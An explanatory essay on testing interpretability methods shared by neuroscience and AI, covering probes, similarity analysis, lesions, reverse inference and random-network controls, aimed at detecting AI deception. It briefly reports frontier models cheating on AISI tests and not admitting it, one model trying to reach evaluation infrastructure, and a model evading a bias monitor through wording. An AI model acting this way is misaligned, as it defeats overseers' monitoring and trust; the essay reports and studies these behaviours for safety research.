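# Using interpretability methods shared by neuroscience and AI to test claims about AI cognition

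## What is being asked, and the methods that brains and models share

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what an artificial neural network does by examining its internal activity and connections. These networks consist of many simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers it receives and passes it on. In large language models, the networks behind chatbots, an automatic training process sets the strengths of billions of connections, so engineers do not know in advance what any particular unit will do. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem for decades and have developed ways to find out what a population of neurons represents and what it contributes to behaviour. AI researchers now use many of the same methods.

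AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing harm, want to know whether these shared methods help answer their questions about AI systems, and what they can conclude from a measured similarity between a brain and a model. A narrower question is whether a claim about a model's goals deserves more trust when researchers have also tried the method behind it on brains.

### Why behaviour may not settle the matter

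Safety researchers often name detecting deception as a main use for interpretability. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, count a system as strategically deceptive when it systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They distinguish this from simpler kinds of deception, such as a stick insect misleading predators by its shape alone or an opossum instinctively playing dead when threatened. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe, and would act differently if the opponent seemed likely to see through it. Only strategic deception gives a system a reason to behave well in tests and badly afterwards, which is why many researchers argue that a capable enough schemer would look much like an honest model from the outside.

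Current models already misbehave in ways that outsiders can see. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. AISI treats its count as a lower bound because its monitor may have missed cases. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. Such logs show what a model did, but not whether it was pursuing a standing aim or had picked up a habit in training of pressing on until a task registers as passed.

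Smith and colleagues discuss a clearer example of the same ambiguity. A research team trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Either a plan to conceal the bias or a reflex without awareness would produce those summaries. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they do not think the behaviour alone shows this.

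A claim that the model had such a plan can be called a goal claim, because it concerns what a system is trying to bring about rather than what it represents or can do. Goal claims are easier to support for animals. Anyone who knows two of an agent's desires, beliefs and actions can make a fair guess at the third, and an animal's desires are seldom in much doubt, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain. Its beliefs also shift with the wording of the prompt, and it will readily play a part that a prompt describes.

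To check a deception detector, a researcher needs examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has such examples for strategic deception. Interpretability methods for dissecting networks have also only recently begun to acquire standard evaluations, according to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), which cites a benchmark with a public leaderboard as one of the first. Researchers can also test a method on a toy network they wired by hand, since they know how it works, but such networks are very different from the AI systems people worry about.

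### Why researchers turn to brains

The brain, like a language model, is a large network that produces flexible behaviour, and researchers know some things about it independently of any one method. People can report what they see, and neurologists have recorded since the 1860s which abilities are lost when a stroke destroys particular tissue. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) makes the most direct case for using this knowledge as a standard. It argues that lesion data separate the computations an ability needs from those it can do without, and that language model interpretability lacks any such outside criterion.

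*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), an earlier roadmap of about a hundred pages, sets out a broader programme. It sorts technical safety work under three headings from a 2018 DeepMind framework. Robustness means that a system responds safely to inputs unlike those it was trained on. Specification means that the system does what its users intend, even when a literal reading of their instructions would have it do something else. Assurance, which includes interpretability, means that people can verify that the system works as intended.

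The roadmap then assesses eight proposals. Some would copy the brain more or less directly, through models of its sensory systems, simulated animals with bodies, or simulations built up from its wiring and biophysics. Others would train AI systems on brain recordings, put them through a curriculum modelled on evolution, infer what the brain's own learning optimises, or scale up existing models of human cognition. The remaining proposal is to use the methods of neuroscience for interpretability. Mineault and colleagues argue that neuroscientists have a head start of several decades in analysing opaque networks, and that their methods could help audit a model for faults that testers had not thought to look for, and correct those faults.

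Mineault and colleagues acknowledge limits to using neuroscience methods on AI. An AI researcher can read every unit and connection, present any input, and edit the network at will, whereas a neuroscientist usually records a small, noisy sample. Much of the neuroscience toolkit exists to cope with noise and missing data, which models don't have. Some of its most powerful tools suit networks whose activity loops back on itself, so they are poorly suited to the transformers behind today's language models. AI researchers may also have already absorbed most of the useful ideas. Mineault and colleagues add that applying AI interpretability methods to neuroscience is underexplored and likely to benefit neuroscience.

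The roadmap recommends borrowing methods, but it does not claim that success on brains shows a method is valid for models. That stronger claim needs its own evidence. Neuroscience is also an incomplete standard, because for many mental abilities no one knows the right answer about the brain to check a method against. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* reports that Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at New York University, told a 2023 workshop that her field was "not delivering" after more than a hundred years. She thought that neuroscience would gain the most from a merger with AI research.

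### The methods, in pairs

**Decoders and probes.** To find out whether a brain region carries information about, say, the category of a picture, a neuroscientist shows a person many pictures, records the region's activity, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the category from the activity. The neuroscientist then tests the classifier on recordings left out of the fitting. This method is called decoding. In AI, the same classifier, fitted to the activity in one layer of a model, is called a probe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, the standard version of decoding for brain scans. The choice of classifier matters in both fields. A very flexible one may itself work out the category from simpler information in the activity, so its success would be weak evidence about what the network had computed.

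**Encoding models** predict activity from features of the stimulus, the reverse of decoding. In comparisons of brains with AI, the features are usually a network's internal activity. The encoding model is then a regression, generally linear, that predicts the recorded brain response to a sentence or picture from the network's response to it. Researchers fit the regression on part of the data and test it on the rest. The accuracy on the held-out part is called the brain score. Because a brain never responds in quite the same way twice, even a perfect model could not predict its responses perfectly. The best result possible given this noise is called the noise ceiling, and many studies divide the brain score by it. For example, a correlation of 0.3 with a ceiling of 0.5 becomes a score of 0.6.

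A good brain score is evidence of brain-model similarity, meaning any measured statistical match between activity in a brain and in an artificial network. (Many papers call this "alignment", a word that also means giving AI systems the right goals.) The score measures only how well the model predicts the brain. *Reverse Predictivity* (2025) tested how well neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing, predict the units of vision models. Even when a model accounted for about half of the variance in the neurons, the neurons did not predict its units equally well.

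**Representational similarity analysis** compares two systems, such as a brain and an artificial network, without fitting one to the other. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both, measures how far apart each system's responses to every pair of stimuli are, and correlates the two lists of distances. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues developed the method for brain recordings in 2008, and others later applied it to artificial networks.

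A small example shows the appeal and limits of comparing systems by the distances between their responses. In a model, the responses to stimuli A and B are 1 apart, those to B and C are 2 apart, and those to A and C are 3 apart. In a brain, the same distances are 2, 4 and 6. Every brain distance is double the model's, so the correlation is 1, the highest possible. Yet the model's distances could come from a single unit with activity 0, 1 and 3, and the brain's from four neurons that each respond with 0, 1 and 3, since the straight-line distance across four identical neurons is √4, or 2, times the distance on one. The mechanisms may differ too, since one system might compute its response from the stimulus while the other retrieves it from a stored table. Three stimuli are also a weak test, because three unequal distances have only six possible orders, so their ranks would match by chance one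 time in six. A hundred stimuli give 4,950 distances, so a close match would be unlikely to arise by chance, but it still wouldn't reveal the mechanism.

A **localizer** is a contrast between two sets of stimuli that ideally differ in a single respect. For example, brain regions that respond more to faces than to objects may have a role in face processing, and this contrast picked out the fusiform face area in humans. In a model, the same contrast picks out units instead of regions. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a localizer yields only a correlation. Some regions of the prefrontal cortex become active when people deceive, for instance, but researchers still dispute whether those regions play any causal role in deception.

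**Lesions and ablation.** Researchers can test what a part of a brain or model causes by damaging or disabling it. In humans, they study lesions from strokes and injuries, or use magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt a patch of cortex. In animals, they can also create lesions experimentally. The counterpart in a model is ablation, in which the researcher sets a unit's activity to zero, replaces it with its average or adds noise, then checks what the model can no longer do. Damage that impairs only one ability is weak evidence of specialisation, since that ability may just be harder. A double dissociation is stronger evidence. For example, damage to one part impairs recognition of faces but not objects, and damage to another impairs recognition of objects but not faces. According to The Transmitter, Katharina Dobs and her team found this pattern in a network they had trained to recognise 450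 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities, although damage to an early layer impaired both abilities equally.

**Stimulation and steering.** Researchers can also add activity. In brains, they drive chosen neurons with electrodes, or with light in animals whose neurons have been made sensitive to it, and observe the effect on behaviour. In a model, they add a direction, which is a particular pattern across many units, to the activity as the model runs. The direction may come from a contrast between two sets of prompts or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise. When Anthropic amplified one such feature in its model Claude, Claude kept steering conversations towards the Golden Gate Bridge. AI researchers can also transplant the activity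 that one input produced into the processing of another, which is rarely feasible in brains. If the output changes accordingly, the transplanted activity was sufficient for the change, though the model might have other routes to the same output.

### A ladder of claims

Researchers tend to describe findings from all these methods in similar terms, saying that the model "represents" this or "wants" that. Such wording can express any of five different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

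| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Information about X is present | A probe predicts X on new data, and does clearly worse on a null model, one known to lack X |
| Two systems organise the information alike | Distances or predictions match on new stimuli, beyond what simpler shared properties of the stimuli explain |
| The system uses the information | Removing or altering it changes behaviour in the expected way and leaves other behaviour alone |
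| The two systems run the same algorithm | Intermediate steps, errors and reactions to interference match, in cases where rival algorithms would differ |
| The system has a stable goal | It pursues one outcome across varied situations, finds new means when the usual ones fail, and neither role-play nor reflex explains this |

The table lists the claims in order of ambition, but a claim can hold even if some of those above it do not. For instance, a researcher can show that a model uses some information without comparing the model with a brain.

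The most common mistake is to assume that a system uses all the information it contains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an object's category can be decoded across large parts of the human visual system, but only some of that information predicts how people categorise. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task never required. Lindsay's team found units in a network trained on images that fired only for certain objects, but when the team traced the flow of information, those units were unrelated to the network's overall ability to recognise things. A neuroscientist recording from such a cell would have had every reason to think it important. Researchers can test whether a system uses information by intervening on it. This is easier in models than in brains, because a researcher can remove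 one piece of information from a model and leave nearly everything else in place.

Interventions can mislead researchers about what a component does. If an experimenter silences a particular song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but if the experimenter destroys the region permanently, the song eventually recovers. Hu and colleagues attribute the sudden breakdown partly to the loss of the region and partly to the disturbance of circuits further along. In language models, after a researcher ablates an attention head, a component that moves information between words, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. Ablating a component can therefore have a large effect even if it does not do the job in question, or a small effect even if it contributes. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which operation a component performs,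 then predicting what should change, where and when, and what should stay the same.

An experiment on mice shows what a pair of interventions can add to recordings. Neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain keep a planned movement ready while the mouse waits to make it. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its usual course, but when they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggested that the two sides are partly redundant modules, each able to restore the other, which no recording of undisturbed activity would have revealed.

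Claims about a shared algorithm need still more evidence. He et al. illustrate this with a cash register, which can add in decimal or in binary. Both methods give the same totals, so telling them apart requires examining the intermediate steps or the mistakes each makes when something goes wrong. Two systems can therefore compute the same thing, and even treat the same inputs as similar, while using different algorithms.

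A goal is harder to identify than an algorithm because identifying it depends on what a system would do in different circumstances. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly does not believe it, it has probably learned a trick that works and has no view of the owner's beliefs. Researchers can test a model in a similar way by changing what it has grounds to believe, for instance about being watched, and checking whether its actions change as they would if it had the supposed goal. Evidence from inside the model can help but may not settle the question either way. A chess program that searches through possible moves may repeatedly launch discovered attacks without any component that represents a discovered attack. Similarly, a model could behave as if it had a goal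 even when a search for a representation of that goal finds nothing.

### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists have long debated whether mental processes can be inferred from brain activity. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of what he called reverse inference. Researchers concluded that people were engaged in process X because area Z was active, and other studies had found Z active during X. For example, one team had concluded from activity in the striatum of rats that suckling pups is more rewarding than cocaine. Such reasoning is not deductively valid, because other processes may activate the same area.

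Poldrack did not want to ban the practice. He recast it as a matter of probability, using Bayes' rule:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) ÷ [P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process)]

Three quantities determine the answer. The hit rate, P(activity | process), is how often the activity appears when the process is present. The false-alarm rate, P(activity | no process), is how often it appears when the process is absent. The prior, P(process), is how likely the process was before the activity was observed. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that the prior depends on the task.

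Poldrack then quantified a textbook case, the inference from activity in Broca's area to language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, a 20-millimetre cube in that area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not. Activity was about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. Observing it would raise the probability that language was involved from 0.5 to 0.69, which by the usual convention counts as weak evidence. The ratio was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube, so activity in a smaller region was stronger evidence of language.

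The same arithmetic applies to a detector for AI systems. Suppose a method detects some process, such as an intention to deceive, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, both measured in human brains, and the prior probability of the process is 0.1. Out of 1,000 cases, the method flags 80 of the 100 that contain the process and 180 of the 900 that do not. The probability that a flag is correct is therefore 80/260, or about 0.31. If the false-alarm rate in a language model is 0.5 and everything else is unchanged, the false flags rise to 450 and the probability falls to 80/530, or about 0.15. This is only slightly above the prior, but the readout looks the same as before. For a flag to be correct at least half the time at this prior, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.09.

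Independent evidence from behaviour can help by raising the prior, as Poldrack also recommended for brains. With a prior of 0.5, the probability after a flag is 0.8 at the lower false-alarm rate and 0.62 at the higher one. Researchers can also avoid the difficulty by designing experiments in which rival theories predict different patterns of activity. Henson (2006) called this use of brain imaging forward inference, and it needs no catalogue of what each region does.

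Error rates measured in brains help only if they carry over to the model, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. They may not carry over well even between groups of people. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* found little evidence that decoders trained on narrow sets of tasks generalise to new research sites, experimental designs and populations. A language model differs from a human brain far more than one laboratory's volunteers differ from another's. The model may lack the process altogether and still show the activity pattern for another reason, such as the topic of the text or an instruction to play a role.

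Researchers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate in the model itself, using cases where they know the process is absent. They can arrange such cases for simple properties, and the easiest null model to build is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that spurious findings are common in the field. For goals, a random network is too easy a test, because it does not behave as though it wanted anything. The informative comparison would be a capable model that acts like a schemer but is known not to be one. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to confirm that a model fits this description.

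## Trying the methods on a microprocessor, a dead salmon and random networks

For claims more modest than those about goals, researchers have systems with known answers, including an old computer chip whose every part engineers understand, a dead salmon, and networks with random weights. If using a method on one of these systems produces a result that contradicts what is known, either the method is flawed or its user made a mistake, and researchers can often find out what went wrong.

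### A chip with a documented design

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the MOS 6502 chip like a laboratory animal. This chip and a nearly identical variant ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed it under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors and the wires between them, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they called its behaviours.

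They also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn one. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts needed to carry it out. These include registers, which each hold a number, and an arithmetic unit, which can add two numbers. The arithmetic unit contains one-bit adders, each made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

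Jonas and Kording lesioned the microprocessor by forcing one transistor at a time permanently on and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while damaging any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and any one of another 200 stopped two. The other 186 each stopped a single game, so a neuroscientist might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. But these transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that have nothing to do with any particular game. The lesions correctly showed which games fail without a given transistor, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that the transistor's function is specific to that game.

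A tuning curve shows how a neuron's activity varies with some feature of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

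Dimensionality reduction, which summarises thousands of signals with a handful, did better. Jonas and Kording rebuilt the transistors' activity during Space Invaders as weighted sums of six shared signals, then compared the six with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One matched the chip's clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the line that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but someone who knew only about them would not know that the chip executes instructions or can add. Jonas and Kording also chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable result. A researcher studying a brain might do the same, with no way to check whether the most interpretable result was correct.

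Other analyses were partly right. One tested whether a region's past activity helps predict another region's activity. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. More data could not have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had all the data. They thought lesions would have revealed more if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was executing. They also thought an adder would have been easier to find for someone who knew to look for one.

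### A salmon and 8,064 tests

The chip's signals were real but easy to misread, while the best-known cautionary tale of brain imaging involved no real signal at all. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with 12 seconds of rest. They then tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the usual threshold of p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

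At that threshold, a voxel containing only noise passes about one time in a thousand, so 8,064 voxels should produce about eight false alarms, and the 130,000 voxels of a typical scan should produce about 130. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, partly because researchers smooth the images, so false alarms tend to come in clumps that look like active regions.

Standard corrections for multiple comparisons deal with this. One limits the chance of a single false alarm in the whole scan, and another limits the expected share of false alarms among the voxels reported. After either correction the salmon had no active voxels, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. Every major software package already offered such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant papers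 published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one, but only 9 of 42 presentations at a conference poster session had. Anyone who searches thousands of model units for one that responds to deception runs the same risk of false alarms and can use the same corrections.

### Random networks

Méloux and colleagues named their paper on AI interpretability after the salmon. They posted it in December 2025 and revised it in November 2026. In place of the fish, they used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. When they gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, a standard analysis of its activity still seemed to find a representation of whether a sentence was favourable.

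The statistical correction used in the salmon study would not work here, because this kind of result may not come from noise. Even a random network turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different patterns of activity, and a probe can learn which patterns go with good reviews. The probe then detects information that was already in the words and that the network did not compute.

Other methods have the same problem. Sparse autoencoders can find seemingly interpretable features in random transformers. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, can also mislead. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a 2018 study that compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks that had random weights or were trained on random labels. Only two of the methods tested fully passed. The others produced very similar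 maps whether or not the network had learned anything useful.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, which also help to sort out the chip and the salmon.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The finding comes from chance variation in limited data | The salmon's 16 voxels |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted kind fits the system well | Sums of six signals as an account of a chip's logic |
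| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two circuits that each reproduce a model's output |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The evidence answers a different question from the one the researcher claims to answer | "Donkey Kong transistors" |

They consider non-identifiability the root of most of the trouble. To define it, they treat an explanation as something that predicts how the network will respond to a set of questions, such as "what is the output if this unit is off?". The error of an explanation *e* is then

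L(e) = the average, over all the questions, of the gap between the network's answer and the answer that e predicts.

The task is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error. If two explanations are tied, more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

Explanations can tie for two reasons. One is underspecification, where the permitted explanations are so flexible that many of them fit, as can happen with an elaborate probe. The main remedy is to permit fewer explanations. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several routes to the same output, any of which is enough on its own. The main remedy there is to ask more questions.

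Méloux and colleagues illustrate overdetermination with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher looks for the responsible circuit by silencing everything outside a candidate. The output still equals X with only A working, and also with only B working, so "A does it" and "B does it" both pass the test perfectly. They are also equally simple, so the researcher can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation. But setting A to 1 while X is 0 changes the output to 1, which wouldn't happen if B alone were responsible. Setting B to 1 rules out "A does it" in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both units.

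In this example the researcher knew which interventions would distinguish between the competing explanations. In a large network, some routes may operate only in certain contexts, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right interventions is an open problem. This matters for safety because removing one circuit for an unwanted behaviour might leave intact another that produces the same behaviour.

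### A test against randomised networks

To guard against dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues propose running the whole analysis again on random versions of the same network. The researcher scores the method on the trained network, scores it on B randomised copies, and computes

p = (1 + the number of randomised copies that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to meet the conventional threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, it is about 0.0099.

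They tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised copies for each. The first was sentiment again, now with 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised copies, although the gap widened in later layers. In the second task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies.

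The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. This time the randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for words before any further processing. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The randomised layers lowered that figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference between the two was clearly significant by the last layers. The model therefore adds some geographical information to its embeddings, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

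The sentiment test measures what the trained layers add to the words, and in film reviews the words alone reveal most of the answer, so the result does not show that BERT fails to detect sentiment. Chaszczewicz describes a similar objection to the saliency test. A method that fails with random weights may still be sensitive to the weights in general, because for some combinations of method and task the architecture alone is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. A failure therefore applies to a particular combination of method, task and network, and a researcher who changes any of the three should run the test again.

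Besides giving the whole network random weights, a researcher can create a null model by randomising a single block, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained copy. Each tests a different claim. For instance, a partly trained copy can show whether the later stages of training added anything.

### A known network in place of the brain

The studies above mostly test claims about what a single system contains. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tests similarity scores between systems. It starts with Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks vision models by how well they predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Very different architectures scored almost the same. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.016 in the inferior temporal cortex, and 0.021 and 0.023 in two earlier areas, V2 and V4. Some models stood out only in V1, the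 first cortical stage of vision, and researchers had built those models to imitate V1. Either all the architectures are about equally good models of the brain, or the score does not distinguish better models from worse ones.

To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew. They had six candidates, including convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image), a transformer, and CORnet-S (which has recurrent connections that feed activity back). Each served in turn as the target. The candidates always included a network with the target's architecture, trained from a different random starting point in all but one case. Having the right architecture among the candidates made the test easier than one on a real brain, as did having noiseless recordings of 3,000 units per layer.

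With linear regression, the usual encoding model, the right architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers in three of the six targets. When the target was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the recurrent CORnet-S sometimes scored highest. A neuroscientist who saw that result in a brain area might have concluded that the area relied on recurrence. For many other layers, the wrong architectures did not score significantly worse than the right one. Centred kernel alignment, a close relative of representational similarity analysis, always ranked the right architecture first, though sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when the analysis used all the target's units instead of a sample.

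The choice of images also affected how clearly the scores separated the right architecture from the wrong ones. Han and colleagues measured this separation with an identifiability index, the score of the right architecture minus the average score of the wrong ones, divided by their sum. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would give 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. The index was lower for images of texture and noise than for more realistic images, even in early layers, although Brain-Score uses texture and noise to test models of the early visual areas. Part of the gap may be due to sample size, since there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 images in each of the other sets.

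Neuroscientists usually want to know about a broad design principle, such as whether the brain uses something like a transformer's attention, and no candidate model will match the brain exactly. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, leaving out the target's exact architecture. The targets were two convolutional networks and a transformer. With regression, the two families did not differ significantly in 3 layers of the first target, 6 of the second and 1 of the third. With centred kernel alignment, the figures were 1, 7 and 7. The families did differ on average in most layers, but the scores of individual networks overlapped so much that comparing one transformer with one convolutional network could easily have favoured the wrong family.

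Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the monkey brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, even though the visual cortex has a different architecture. A model with exactly the brain's architecture might score no higher than AlexNet, so a brain score does not measure how close a model's architecture is to the brain's.

### Does it matter that a chip neither evolved nor learned?

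Many neuroscientists would reply to Jonas and Kording that engineers designed the 6502 as a general-purpose machine. The games are in the software, so no part of the chip could be specialized for Donkey Kong. But evolution and learning can specialize parts of a brain for particular tasks, and training can do the same in an artificial network. In the network that Dobs's team lesioned, training had specialized some parts for faces.

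Jonas and Kording anticipated this reply, pointing out that brains also contain many modules that can switch their inputs and outputs, and rhythms that may act as clocks. They see little reason to expect the same methods to reveal more about brains. That seems too strong, because these resemblances do not show that specialised parts are as rare in brains as in the chip, and lesions can find such parts where they exist. The reply therefore weakens the argument from the Donkey Kong transistors to brains. It is less convincing for language models, which people also use as general-purpose machines. The prompt sets the task, much as the game cartridge did for the chip, so a unit that is necessary for one kind of prompt may be doing some routine job that other prompts happen not to require.

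The warning about tuning curves also holds for trained neural networks. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that these networks are a better testing ground than a microprocessor because they share basic properties with brains, such as units that sum weighted inputs from many others. She cites several studies in which the sharpness of individual units' tuning mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists' interest in it would suggest. In some, networks with more sharply tuned units performed worse.

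Single lesions can also mislead in evolved networks. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) damaged every unit and connection of a small network that played an arcade game, one at a time and in combinations. Neuro4ML, an online course, says the network was produced with an evolutionary algorithm. Fakhar and Hilgetag argue that it is hard to isolate each part's contribution with lesions, because functions often arise from groups of interacting parts. In the two-unit circuit, for example, removing A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the output.

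The other failures did not involve chips. The salmon's brain had evolved like any other, and Han and colleagues used only trained networks as targets. The randomised BERT had learned nothing, but a probe's inability to distinguish it from the trained version is still a flaw.

### Could a method fail on brains and models in the same way?

If a method seems to work on both a brain and a model, the second success adds little evidence if whatever could make an unsound method look successful on one would also do so on the other. Suppose that a sound method would pass a given test with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.2, and that the method is initially as likely to be sound as not. One pass raises the probability that it is sound to 0.8, and a second, independent pass raises it to about 0.94. But if whatever produced the first pass also guarantees the second, the probability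 stays at 0.8, however different the two systems are.

Researchers often give brains and models the same stimuli, with labels chosen by the same people, and analyse both with the same linear regressions. A probe that reads sentiment from words will succeed on any system whose activity reflects which words it received, including a human brain, a trained model and a random network. Researchers' expectations can carry over too. Lindsay warns that researchers may credit a method with finding an answer they already knew, even though their own knowledge guided the analysis. She recommends using a method to form a hypothesis about a trained network that nobody yet understands, then running an experiment on the network that could disprove the hypothesis.

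A test on brains can therefore add confidence in a method for AI only if it could have exposed the fault that people worry about in the model. For example, a probe for sentiment might rely on individual words. Testing it on the brains of people reading ordinary film reviews could not reveal this, because favourable and hostile reviews contain different words. Testing it with reviews that have opposite verdicts but use the same words in a different order could reveal it, in a brain or in a model.

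## How well language models predict brain activity, and why

For vision models, Han and colleagues found that a high brain score need not mean a brain-like architecture. Researchers have drawn larger conclusions from language models' scores. In the most cited study of this kind, *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) reported that the best models predicted nearly as much of the activity in the brain's language areas as any model could. They took this as evidence that the brain understands language partly by predicting upcoming words. Later analyses traced much of the match to the way the study divided its data, and much of the remainder to simple properties of the text, such as a sentence's position in its passage. Some similarity seems to remain under better controls, but it is much smaller and supports a more modest conclusion.

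### The 2021 result

Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models, ranging in complexity from static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, to transformers, which adjust each word's representation to its context. The brain recordings came from three earlier experiments, two of which used functional MRI (fMRI), a scan that tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity.

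| Data | Task | Recording | People | Noise ceiling | Score of GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Reading 627 sentences in short passages, one sentence at a time | fMRI | 10, over two experiments | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Sentences | Reading 52 eight-word sentences, one word at a time | Electrodes on the brain's surface | 5 | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Stories | Listening to 8 stories of about five minutes | fMRI | 5 | 0.20 | 32% |

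Schrimpf and colleagues analyzed only the voxels and electrodes that responded more to sentences than to strings of nonwords in a localizer task. For each layer of each language model, they fitted a linear encoding model on 80% of the material and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this five times so that every item was tested once. They divided the correlation between predicted and measured responses by a noise ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, they measured how well other people's recordings predicted one person's, and extrapolated to an unlimited number of people. Each language model's brain score was the score of its best layer.

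GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, did best overall. However, its scores of nearly 100% are percentages of a low ceiling. A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about 10% of the variance in a voxel's responses, and one of 0.17 to about 3%. For the stories, a score of 32% with a ceiling of 0.20 means a correlation of 0.064, or about 0.4% of the variance.

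Schrimpf and colleagues compared models and found that those better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Models with higher brain scores were also better at predicting how long people took to read each word. From these comparisons, the researchers concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes" how the brain comprehends language.

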